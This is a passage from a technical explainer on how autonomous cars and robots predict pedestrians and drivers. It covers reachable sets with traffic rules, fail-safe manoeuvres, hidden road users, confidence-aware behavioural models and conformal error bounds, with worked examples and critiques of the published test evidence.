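From then on, the software also calculates a second region by expanding the disc as it was at $t_v$ in all directions at $v_{\max}$ metres per second. It keeps only the overlap between the two regions.

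Suppose a woman walks along the pavement at 1.4 m/s. After 2 seconds, the centre of the disc is 2.8 metres ahead of her starting point and its radius is 1.2 metres. She could have reached 2 m/s after one second, so the second region reduces the furthest point she could reach from 4.0 to 3.7 metres. The software then adds 0.35 metres for the size of her body and an allowance for measurement error.

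Under the model's assumptions, each region includes every position she can reach, so their overlap does too. Each region may also include positions she can't reach. The software calculates the regions for short intervals of time rather than single moments, so it doesn't miss places where she could cross the car's path between two checks.

### What the traffic rules exclude

Physical limits alone would place many people on the pavement in the road within a few seconds, and a car could hardly drive past them. Koschi and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the region that the rules allow:

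$$\mathcal O(t) = \mathcal O_{\text{dyn}}(t)\cap\mathcal O_{\text{rule}}(t)$$

Here $\mathcal O_{\text{dyn}}$ is the region within the physical limits. At first, $\mathcal O_{\text{rule}}$ contains only the pavements and the crossings where the pedestrian has priority. The researchers took four rules from the Vienna Convention and gave each a condition that switches it off:

| Rule | Condition that switches it off | What the software adds to the allowed area |
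|---|---|---|
| Use a crossing only with priority | The person is on a crossing without priority, or the software has dropped the rule against crossing elsewhere | All crossings |
| Stop at the kerb | The person can't stop before entering the road | A circle with the radius of the person's stopping distance plus body size |
| Don't cross away from a crossing | The person can't stop within the areas allowed so far, or is already too far into the road | A corridor 2 metres wide, straight across the road |
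| Don't walk in the road | Any part of the person's body is in the road | A strip 1 metre wide along the edge |

The third rule reflects a duty to take the shortest path when crossing away from a crosswalk. "Too far into the road" means further than 1 metre or the radius of the stopping circle, whichever is larger.

The software never switches off the limits on speed and acceleration. If it measures a value above a limit, it raises that limit to slightly more than the measured value.

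### A pedestrian steps into the road

Now suppose the woman turns and walks straight towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s, away from any crossing. If she slows down at 0.6 m/s², she needs

$$\frac{1.4^2}{2\times 0.6}\approx 1.6\text{ m}$$

to stop. As long as the front of her body is further than that from the kerb, the predicted region ends at the kerb, and a car may plan to pass at full speed.

With exact measurements, the software drops the stopping rule when she is 1.6 metres from the road, about 1.2 seconds before she enters it. The software then allows for her stepping into the road, but only as far as she needs to stop. When she reaches the kerb, the predicted region extends about 1.6 metres beyond it, far enough to reach a car in the nearest lane. As soon as part of her body is in the road, the software adds the strip along the edge. If she keeps walking and can no longer stop within these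 areas, it predicts that she will cross the whole road.

Koschi and colleagues demonstrate the last change with a recorded pedestrian who had just stepped into the road at 1.40 m/s. Their first prediction didn't include the pedestrian reaching the other side. Half a second later, the pedestrian had taken another step and sped up to 1.58 m/s, and the updated prediction included a full crossing.

They also simulated a car travelling at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) towards a pedestrian who approaches a crossing against a red signal. The pedestrian can't stop before the kerb, so the software predicts that the pedestrian will step into the road, and the planner finds a path that swerves into the adjacent left lane. The proof that this path is safe still assumes that the pedestrian stops soon after entering the road.

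Half a second later, the pedestrian is on the crossing, and the software accounts for the possibility that they will cross the whole road. At 13.8 m/s, the car can avoid a collision only by swerving, which a vehicle in the next lane could block. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), it could still brake in time. A planner that compares such options in advance could slow the car by 5 km/h and keep both braking and swerving available.

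### Evidence from people who only walk

The researchers checked the physical limits against the movements of 11 pedestrians recorded from a moving vehicle. Every recorded position over the next 2 seconds was inside the predicted region, a coverage of 100%. Coverage was also 100% for 389 pedestrians in the BIWI dataset, filmed on a street in Zurich.

These results mainly concern nominal behaviour. The test included only people who walked throughout, so it couldn't show what happens when someone runs. The default acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² also came from the BIWI recordings, so the second test partly checks the limit against the data used to set it.

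Generous allowances for measurement error made full coverage easier to achieve. For the 11 pedestrians, the allowance for speed error ranged from 0.21 to 1.5 m/s. Over 2 seconds, an allowance of 1.5 m/s extends the region by 3 metres, while the acceleration limit extends it by 1.2 metres. The coverage tests also left out the traffic rules. Koschi and colleagues illustrate the rules with examples but don't measure how often people stay within the areas the rules allow.

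In the later paper *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) extended the method to more road users and raised the default acceleration limit for pedestrians to 1 m/s². They ran the prediction in a BMW on four 17-kilometre drives in ordinary traffic near Munich. Measured movement sometimes exceeded the assumed limits, and the software had to raise the limit on acceleration in 6.91% of 15,650 pedestrian cases and the limit on speed in 5.83%. The total seems to count the same person again at each planning step.

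Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the updates across all road users to measurement error or an incomplete model of the surroundings. This explanation is plausible, since one pedestrian's acceleration limit rose to 7.41 m/s². But even if only one in a hundred of the acceleration cases was real, the rate would be about 7 in 10,000, which is seven times the out-of-set rate in the earlier example.

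They consider the defaults reasonable because the raised limits were on average only slightly higher. For pedestrians, however, the raised limits averaged 2.18 m/s², more than twice the default, and 3.39 m/s, which is a running speed.

### Keeping a verified way out

A planner that uses reachable sets to reject dangerous plans needs a safe alternative to follow. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, propose a safety layer that always keeps a fallback plan ready. They aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car doesn't cause an accident as long as other road users behave legally.

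In Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), the car's ordinary planner proposes a path. The safety layer predicts the reachable sets of all nearby road users, then looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that branches off the proposed path at the last moment when the car can still avoid every set. The manoeuvre must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as stopped outside an intersection.

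If the layer finds such a manoeuvre, the car follows the first part of the proposed path and keeps the manoeuvre in reserve. A moment later, the planner proposes a new path and the layer repeats the check. If the new path fails the check, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has. The argument is by induction, as in RSS, because the car starts with a safe manoeuvre and gives it up only when it has found another.

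This allows the car to drive normally most of the time, because a proposed path needs only a safe exit and doesn't have to avoid every possible movement of other road users all the way to its end. It also lets developers use a planner that they can't verify, including a trained network. Pek and Althoff note in a related paper that many earlier verification methods provided no alternative when a plan failed and were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second.

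Pek tested the layer in 127 runs on a closed track near Munich, using a BMW, foam dummies, and simulated cars and pedestrians. In some runs, a deliberately bad planner proposed random paths. In two of the runs that Pek describes in detail, the dummy stood still beside the lane while the software received simulated movement of a pedestrian entering the lane at 1.5 m/s. The car swerved around the simulated pedestrian at about 12 m/s.

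Pek also applied the layer to recordings of a left turn, a lane change and a jaywalking pedestrian in the Munich area. He used three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. In the left turn and jaywalking recordings, the layer repeatedly switched to fail-safe manoeuvres, which kept even this planner from causing a collision.

In the jaywalking case, a pedestrian who was looking at a phone while walking along the pavement suddenly crossed the road. Pek removed the rule against crossing before the pedestrian left the pavement, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make that decision. The test shows that the car responds safely once the rule is gone, but not that the software would have dropped the rule in time.

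Evidence from public roads is also limited. During the drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction live but calculated the car's paths afterwards, because they didn't have official approval to let the software drive. They found safe paths in all but a few situations, which suggests the sets are usually small enough for dense traffic. In a separate test, a car drove itself through a parking lot at 2 m/s and stopped for a pedestrian who blocked its way.

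### A rule dropped too late

A fail-safe manoeuvre avoids only the regions that the software predicted when it checked the manoeuvre. If a road user then moves outside their predicted region, the software enlarges it, but the stored manoeuvre may lead into the new area. The induction fails at that point, and there may be no time to find another safe manoeuvre.

The stopping rule gives useful warning of a steady walker. The woman walking at 1.4 m/s triggers it 1.2 seconds before she reaches the kerb, and she needs another half second to reach a car whose side is 0.75 metres into the road. The total of 1.7 seconds is about how long the car in the earlier braking example needs to stop from 50 km/h.

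A pedestrian who starts from a standstill gives much less warning. Suppose a man stands half a metre from the kerb and sets off towards the road, accelerating at 2 m/s². At first he could easily stop before the kerb, so the software keeps the rule for about 0.3 seconds. By then he is less than 0.8 seconds from the car's path. If the software also measures his acceleration, it drops the rule even later. It raises its limit on his acceleration to about 2 m/s², and because the same limit applies to braking, it assumes for longer that he could stop before the kerb. The warning then shrinks to about 0.6 seconds.

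Uncertain measurements also delay the response. The software drops the stopping rule only when a person could not stop in time from any position and speed consistent with the measurements. With the smallest errors allowed for in the 2018 test, the warning before the woman enters the road falls from 1.2 to about 0.7 seconds. With the largest speed error, 1.5 m/s, the measurements would be consistent with her standing still, so the software wouldn't drop the rule before she entered the road. A larger allowance for error makes the physical region safer but delays the detection of a violation.

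The software is similarly slow to raise the physical limits. In the earlier braking example, the running child accelerates at 3 m/s² up to 4 m/s. After half a second, the child is moving at 1.5 m/s, which is below the 2 m/s limit. Even if the software has measured the acceleration correctly, it predicts that the child will cover at most 3.0 metres in the next 1.5 seconds, plus any allowance for error. The child actually covers 5.0 metres. The software raises the limit only after the child has exceeded it, and then only to 0.1 m/s above the measured speed.

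Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that people sometimes break the assumptions. They argue that a guarantee based on legal behaviour is better than none, and that a car can switch to reducing harm when it can no longer avoid a collision. This is a fair defence of using the method, but it doesn't reduce how often road users move outside the predicted set.

### Dropping rules earlier

Developers can avoid some of the delay by acting on signs that come before the violation. Koschi and colleagues suggest using a program that predicts intentions to switch off the rules directly. *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies intention estimates together with formal safety monitoring for a small vehicle in a pedestrian zone.

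Combining a violation classifier with this kind of prediction is attractive because false alarms don't make the proof less safe. Dropping a rule can only enlarge the predicted region, so a false alarm only makes the drive slower or less direct. But for anyone the classifier misses, the software falls back on the original conditions.

Koschi and colleagues also suggest dropping the rules in advance for a child playing beside the road, and widening the corridor and the strip. The predicted region would then include the road before the child moved. However, it would still be too small with the same physical limits. From a standing start, the default acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² allows 1.2 metres in 2 seconds, while the running child covers 5.3 metres. A developer would have to raise both limits near children, and the car would have to drive more slowly past them.

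New tools could make it easier to add rules to the prediction. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) presents a program that can remove every rule-breaking state from a reachable set, and suggests using it for set-based prediction. Adding rules would make the sets smaller and the car less cautious, but people could break any of the added rules.

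### People hidden behind parked cars

Software can't identify a violation by someone it hasn't detected. Researchers therefore place assumed road users, often called phantoms, wherever a real one could be hiding. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) was an early application of set-based methods to this problem. Koschi and Althoff put phantoms at the edges of the car's field of view. A phantom pedestrian can face in any direction and move at any speed up to the limit.

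The software predicts phantoms in the same way as people it has detected, so it applies the traffic rules to them too. By default, it assumes that a phantom on the pavement will stay there unless the phantom has priority on a crossing. The software cannot observe a phantom heading for the kerb, so nothing triggers it to drop this rule. To allow for a child who runs out between parked cars, a developer has to drop the rule from the start.

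The tests by Koschi and Althoff provide little evidence about such children. Their simulated intersection included phantom vehicles, cyclists and static obstacles, but no phantom pedestrians. In the tests on public roads, they treated the car's field of view as a rectangle of 100 by 60 metres, with no hidden areas behind parked cars.

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, calculated what happens when a car assumes that someone is about to step out of every gap large enough to hide a person. If the possible collision point is $\Delta s$ metres ahead, the car can stop before it only at a speed below

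$$v_{\sup} = \sqrt{t_R^2a^2 + 2a\,\Delta s} - t_Ra$$

Here $t_R$ is the response time and $a$ is the braking deceleration. The limit applies only if the hidden person could reach the car's path before the car passes. Graubohm and colleagues chose a response time of 1 second, braking at 6.5 m/s² and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s. The limit is then 39 km/h at 20 metres, 24 km/h at 10 metres and 14 km/h at 5 metres. For a car passing 1 metre from a large parked camper van, the limit briefly falls below 1 m/s.

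The researchers also simulated a car squeezing past three camper vans with a gap of only 32.5 centimetres, on a street with a limit of 30 km/h:

| Assumptions about hidden people | Lowest calculated speed limit | Average speed beside the vans | Time for the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No extra limit | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Moderate | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

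Under the moderate assumptions, the car nearly stops at each van, even though these assumptions exclude a running child. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that driving this way is unsuitable. They want the public, not developers alone, to decide which of these collisions a car must be able to avoid.

Graubohm and colleagues find the published guidance on RSS contradictory. It describes slowing for every hidden area as too defensive, but clears the car of responsibility for hitting a pedestrian only if the car's average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. They estimate that meeting this condition could require driving at less than 10 km/h near hidden areas.

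More space helps far more than small changes in speed. A walker 1 metre from the car's path can reach it in about 0.6 seconds, which is less than the car's assumed response time, so no steady speed is safe. At 3 metres, the formula from the earlier braking example gives a safe speed of about 41 km/h with the same values. A faster response also helps. Cutting the response time to 0.3 seconds would allow about 15 km/h at 1 metre. But if a child were running at 4 m/s, a car with a one-second response time would have no safe speed even at 3 metres.

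*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes how a car can also use what it saw earlier to narrow down where hidden people could be, as it moves and sees more of the street. If the car saw a second ago that the first 5 metres of a gap were empty, someone moving at no more than 2 m/s must now be at least 3 metres from the near end. The car can therefore drive faster without losing the proof, although a child running at 4 m/s could be only 1 metre from that end.

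Other methods give up worst-case assumptions to avoid excessive caution. *Don't double it* (2026) describes learned methods that divide hidden areas into a grid and estimate the probability that each cell contains someone. These estimates let a car slow down more outside a school than beside an empty field, but there is no longer a proof that it can stop. The methods also depend on recordings in which children running out from between parked cars are extremely rare.

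## Lowering trust in a model when a person departs from it

Set-based prediction can drop a traffic rule after someone breaks it, but only if a developer has specified the rule and what counts as breaking it. A more general method compares a person's behaviour with a behavioural model's predictions and lowers trust in the model as the two diverge. It can therefore respond to a pedestrian who goes somewhere unexpected without breaking any law.

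### Choices that are usually good

The method builds on the noisily rational model, in which people usually choose actions that serve their goal but sometimes don't. A person in situation $x$ takes action $u$ with probability

$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the action to the person, and $\beta$ sets how strongly value influences the choice. All actions are equally likely when $\beta$ is zero, and the person almost always picks the one with the highest value when $\beta$ is very large.

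Suppose a woman is heading for a bus stop 10 metres away, and her next step takes her 1 metre forwards, backwards or to either side. The value of a step is minus the total distance she then has to walk, which gives −10 for forwards, −11.05 for either side and −12 for backwards. The probabilities are:

| $\beta$ | Forwards | Each side | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
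| 1 | 54% | 19% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 24% |

Researchers traditionally interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) interprets it as confidence in the model. If the woman walks around a puddle that the software hasn't detected, her path looks irrational under a model that includes only her destination, although she has a good reason for it. The software can't identify that reason, but it can calculate that the model fits her movement poorly.

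### Updating the confidence

The software keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After every observed action, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x;\beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

It then forecasts the person's movement under each value and averages the forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. When someone acts unexpectedly, the low values become more probable and the forecast spreads out.

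A version with only two possibilities shows how fast this happens. Suppose the software starts with a 95% probability that the model fits a pedestrian and 5% that it doesn't. She then takes a step towards the road that has a probability of 2% if the model fits and 20% if it doesn't. The chance that the model doesn't fit becomes

$$\frac{0.05\times0.20}{0.05\times0.20+0.95\times0.02}\approx 34\%$$

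If the software gets one such observation every half second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 7 metres between observations:

| Surprising observations | Chance that the model doesn't fit | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 s | 0 m |
| 1 | 34% | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| 2 | 84% | 1.0 s | 13.9 m |
| 3 | 98% | 1.5 s | 20.8 m |

In the earlier braking example, a car at this speed needed 23.0 metres to stop, but it needs 36.9 metres if it waits for the second observation before responding. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path who walks at 1.4 m/s reaches it in 2.1 seconds, during which the car covers 29.8 metres. If she sets off when the car is between 29.8 and 36.9 metres away, the car can neither stop in time nor pass first. Responding after the first observation, at 34%, shrinks that range to about 20 centimetres. A planner should therefore start slowing the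 car well before it is certain that the model has failed.

A faster camera doesn't remove the delay, because the evidence comes from how far the person has moved, and moving takes time. If half a second of walking multiplies the odds of a poor fit over a good one by ten, and the camera takes five readings in that time, each reading multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

### A drone and a coffee spill

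Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The drone's planner rejected any position where the predicted chance of a collision exceeded 1%. They compared updating the confidence with fixing it at $\beta=10$ or $\beta=0.05$.

In the first test, people walked straight to a known destination, and all three versions of the drone performed similarly. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The version that updated its confidence generally stayed further from them than either version with fixed confidence, and arrived sooner. In the third, people walked to two known destinations and then to an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances from people, but the one that updated its confidence arrived several seconds sooner.

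These results show that the method can make a robot both safer and faster when its model is incomplete, but they are weaker evidence that it would do the same for cars. The drone's planner assumed a top speed of 0.25 m/s, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 55 times as fast. Infrared cameras in a laboratory measured the walkers' positions about 235 times a second. The walkers were recordings, so they couldn't react to the drone.

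### How long doubt takes to build up

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the delay. They modelled how a person's movements change the software's belief, and searched for the movements that would change it fastest. In their example, the model expected a pedestrian in a simulated bookshop to walk to the door. Starting from even odds, the software needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that the model didn't fit, depending on where the person started. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 to 38 metres in that time.

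These are the shortest possible delays, because they assume that the person moves in the most revealing way. The delay was longest in cramped parts of the shop, where every available step could be part of a route to the door. It also grew when the software started with more trust in the model. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots be more cautious in confined places. Someone squeezing between parked cars may be in a similar position, since the gap leaves few directions to walk.

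Normal behaviour beforehand can also lengthen the delay. Suppose the pedestrian in the two-possibility example starts with five ordinary steps, each with a probability of 60% if the model fits and 25% if it doesn't. The chance of a poor fit falls from 5% to 0.07%. Two surprising steps then raise it only to 6%, and it takes four to reach 87%. Fisac and colleagues limit this effect by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equality after each observation, so that older evidence counts for less.

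If developers know how long the software may take to learn a driver's intention, they can plan around the delay. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left while an oncoming driver might either turn or go straight on. The car's planner prepared a manoeuvre for each case and committed to one at a set time. When it committed after about a third of a second, a rule-of-thumb value, the cars often collided unless the software had started with the right guess. When the software started with even odds and the planner waited for the longest calculated learning time, the cars were 0.55 metres apart on average at their closest. The automated car also got further than one that guarded against both cases throughout. But the calculation of the learning time excluded any action with a probability below 27% given the driver's true intention, so the software could take longer to learn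 the intention of a driver who behaves strangely enough.

Like dropping a traffic rule, the update gives little warning when someone suddenly sets off from the kerb, because it begins only when that person moves.

### Drivers who respond to the vehicle

The 2018 method assumes that people ignore the robot. Drivers usually respond to it, and a merging car programmed to expect no cooperation can wait a long time for a gap. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to include these responses.

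In their model, the other driver is either a leader, who expects the automated car to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to it. The software estimates the driver's role and the confidence in the model together. It discards any manoeuvre with a probability below 0.001, then finds the hardest acceleration, braking and steering among those that remain.

These limits feed into a safety monitor, which overrides the planner when the automated car reaches the edge of a set of unsafe situations. The set contains every situation in which the car might be unable to avoid a collision within 2 seconds if the other driver did the worst thing the limits allow. When confidence is high, the limits are narrow and the monitor seldom intervenes. As confidence falls, the limits widen towards everything the other car can physically do.

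Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with one that always assumes the physical worst case. The table gives the override rate, a measure of how often the monitor took control:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, with confidence | Motorway, worst case | Motorway, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
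| Ignores the automated car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No run ended in a collision. The last row is the most relevant to abnormal behaviour, because the driver ignored the car and the monitor became almost as cautious as the worst-case version. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate but kept the leader and follower roles, 25% of the roundabout encounters with this driver ended in a collision. When they instead kept the confidence estimate but assumed that drivers never respond, the monitor overrode the planner about as often as the worst-case version did, even with a cooperative driver.

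Each row covers only 20 encounters per road type, so zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The driver who ignored the car also held a constant acceleration and steering rate, which is easier to recognise than a sudden swerve.

The researchers then replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. Their monitor flagged some as unsafe, but fewer than the worst-case monitor did. This is good evidence that their monitor is less cautious in ordinary traffic, though a replay can't show whether it would prevent a crash.

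### Looking up the reachable set

Every change in confidence changes the limits on what the other driver might do, and therefore changes the reachable set. Recalculating the set with conventional methods is usually too slow for a moving car. Tian and colleagues computed a collection of sets in advance for the car to pick from while driving. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, trained a neural network to produce the set for any confidence level within a range. Their problem had 14 dimensions, while conventional methods are typically limited to six. Checking for a collision took 3.7 milliseconds on average.

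They applied the method to Trajectron++, a learned predictor that outputs one bell curve for the other driver's steering and another for acceleration. The software widens both curves by a factor of $1/\sqrt\beta$, where $\beta$ is the confidence in the model. Confidence ranges from 1, which leaves the curves unchanged, to 0.03, which makes them 5.8 times as wide. The software then uses the middle 7.5% of each curve as the limits on steering and acceleration, and looks up everywhere the other car could go in 3 seconds within those limits.

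Nakamura and Bansal tested this on two unusual manoeuvres from nuScenes. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver failed to yield at a stop sign while the cars nearby stood still, which led Trajectron++ to predict that this car would stay put too. The automated car approached at 21 m/s (76 km/h) and could only brake:

| | U-turn | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stop line when the car detected the danger, with confidence | 52.5 m | 47.8 m |
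| The same distance without confidence | 10.5 m | 5.8 m |
| Result with confidence | Stopped in time | Stopped in time |
| Result without confidence | Collision | Collision |

In both cases, the confidence estimate gave about 2 seconds of extra warning, which was enough but left little margin. The car would need 47.3 metres to stop from this speed, given the half-second response and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier example.

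Two cases can't show how often the method works. The researchers chose them because they expected the predictor to do badly, and they tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on the same two cases. They didn't report how often the method would brake for drivers who were behaving normally.

The limits are also narrow even at the lowest confidence level, where the middle 7.5% of the widened curve covers only about 41% of the original one. More than half of the probability in the original prediction for a given moment therefore lies outside the limits. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the set allows the driver to hold the most extreme steering and acceleration for the whole 3 seconds, which few drivers do. The software also blends the two extreme confidence levels in proportion to their probabilities. If the lowest level has a probability of 84%, the curves are only 2.3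 times as wide as the originals, and they approach the full 5.8 times only when that probability is close to 100%.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the original method. It speeds up the method by simulating thousands of walkers, each with its own destination and confidence level, in parallel on a graphics processor. For one person, it produces about 125 forecasts a second. In the experiments, a wheeled robot moved at up to 1.1 m/s in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, and one experiment included five people.

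The trials also produced some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and a poor match between the model and the people. Among several people, the robot was too cautious because the forecasts filled most of the free space. To fix this, the researchers set the predicted probability of fast movement close to zero for anyone the camera detected as stationary. That suits a room, but on a street the forecast would miss someone who is standing at the kerb and about to run.

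For cars, *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the confidence value with a range of accelerations learned for each driver. In the tests, the range started deliberately small, at about 0.2 m/s² forwards or backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Whenever a driver's acceleration fell outside the range, the software enlarged the range to include it. The planner always prepared two paths with the same beginning, one for efficient driving and one that avoided everywhere the driver could reach using accelerations within the range.

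In simulated motorway traffic based on real recordings, the results were:

| Planner | Collision rate | Average speed | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single predicted path for each driver | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Fixed range of ±3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| Learned range | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

The planner that used the learned range avoided collisions and drove almost as fast as the riskiest planner. However, 27.27% is 3 out of 11, which suggests very few runs. If there were 11, the true collision rate with the learned range could still be as high as 24%. A range that starts at 0.2 m/s² also excludes almost all real braking until the driver has braked once. Yang and colleagues note that a developer can start with the worst case instead, but the range only grows, so the car would then stay as cautious as the worst-case planner.

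Faster hardware may also remove the need to look up stored sets. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver that recalculates the sets during operation. For cars, the sets could then reflect the current road grip and the worst behaviour now expected of other drivers, but the paper lists this as a future application.

### Noise, and what replaces the model

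Low confidence in the model can come from sensor error rather than the person's behaviour. If each measured position is typically off by 20 centimetres, two measurements half a second apart give a speed error of about 0.6 m/s. At a tenth of a second apart, the error is 2.8 m/s, twice walking speed, so a steady walker appears to dart about and the vehicle slows down unnecessarily.

Allowing for more measurement error prevents this but delays the response to a real departure, as in set-based prediction. In the earlier example, if the larger allowance cuts the ratio between the two probabilities from 10 to 3, two surprising steps raise the chance of a poor fit to 32% instead of 84%.

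Ordinary drivers can also look irrational at certain moments. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) estimated drivers' rationality from recorded left turns and found that it changed with distance from the point where the two paths cross. In each encounter, one driver's rationality rose as the driver approached that point, while the other's peaked 12 metres before it. A low value far from the crossing point may therefore be normal, and a monitor that ignores distance could wrongly flag it as a sign of danger.

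Even when the software correctly lowers its confidence in its model of a person, it needs another forecast, and the 2018 method's alternative is weak. With $\beta$ near zero, the method assumes that the person picks a new direction at random at every step, so the steps largely cancel out. Suppose a pedestrian moves at 1.4 m/s and picks one of four directions every half second. Her chance of getting 3 metres closer to the road within 3 seconds is about 0.3%, although she could walk that far in 2.1 seconds. A planner with a 1% collision limit could therefore drive past her at full speed even with no confidence left in its model. Shorter time steps make this worse, because they give her more chances to turn back. This may explain why the drone with confidence fixed at a low level came closer to people at the coffee spill than the drone that updated its confidence.

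Reachable sets handle this better because they include the possibility that someone keeps going in one direction. But *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists pedestrians who turn more sharply than the assumed limit, and people detected too late, among the remaining causes of failure. It adds that several pedestrians can together block every escape route even when the robot could avoid each of them alone.

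### What is guaranteed

Fisac and colleagues combine two guarantees. The first is a worst-case limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path, which holds as long as its flight model and the assumed disturbances, such as wind, are right. The second is a limit on the probability of a collision, which depends on the forecast of how the person will move. The researchers acknowledge that any such guarantee depends on the model behind it.

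Their estimate of that probability is also optimistic because it uses the riskiest single moment of a path instead of the total over all moments. If the risk is 0.9% at each of three moments, the total could be as high as 2.7%, but the planner would still accept the path under its 1% limit. Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone keeps replanning and can correct itself as the risk rises. That is reasonable for a slow drone, but a car at 50 km/h may have no safe correction left a second later.

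The guarantees of Tian and colleagues' monitor and Yang and colleagues' planner depend on the current limits and on the assumed accuracy of the measurements. Yang and colleagues state that their proof depends on the learned range. Nakamura and Bansal add another condition, because a neural network only approximates the reachable set and could leave out positions the other car can reach.

None of these proofs covers the time between when a person departs from the model and when the limits have widened enough. For that period, the only evidence is that the methods reduced collisions, kept larger distances or saved time in the cases tested. How many collisions they would prevent on the road depends on how many people depart from the model gradually enough for the software to detect it, which none of these experiments measured in ordinary traffic.

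## Statistical error bounds and the people they miss

Engineers can also use a statistical method called conformal prediction to measure how wrong a behavioural model tends to be, then keep the vehicle that far from the positions the model predicts for other road users. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, so it works with any trained network. The resulting error bound covers a chosen share of people, such as 95%, but the other 5% can include everyone who behaves dangerously.

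### From past errors to a region

A developer first trains a predictor, then runs it on separate recordings called the calibration set. For each of the $k$ people in that set, the developer measures the error, for example the distance between the predicted and true positions two seconds ahead. The errors are then sorted from smallest to largest, $R^{(1)} \le \dots \le R^{(k)}$. For an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is

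$$C = R^{(p)},\qquad p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

With 999 people and $\delta = 5\%$, $p$ is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the software draws a circle of radius 1.2 metres around each new prediction. The next person will be inside it with at least 95% probability.

The proof relies on ranking the new person's error with the other 999. If nothing sets the new person apart, that error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. A bad predictor makes the circle larger but doesn't change the percentage.

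The argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling all the cases wouldn't change their joint probability. Pedestrians picked at random from the same streets and hours meet this condition, but successive moments from one drive don't, because they resemble each other more than they resemble moments from a new drive. For this reason, *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) treats a whole drive as one case and uses the worst value in it, so a thousand recorded moments from 20 drives count as 20 cases.

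The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so the set actually collected may give a bound that is slightly too small (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*). With 999 calibration cases, the true coverage is between about 93.6% and 96.3% for 95 out of 100 sets.

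### Planning around the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these regions into a planner that keeps the vehicle away from each predicted position by at least a safety distance plus the bound. With a safety distance of 0.5 metres and a bound of 1.2 metres, the vehicle stays at least 1.7 metres from the person's predicted position. If the person is within 1.2 metres of that position, the real gap is at least 0.5 metres.

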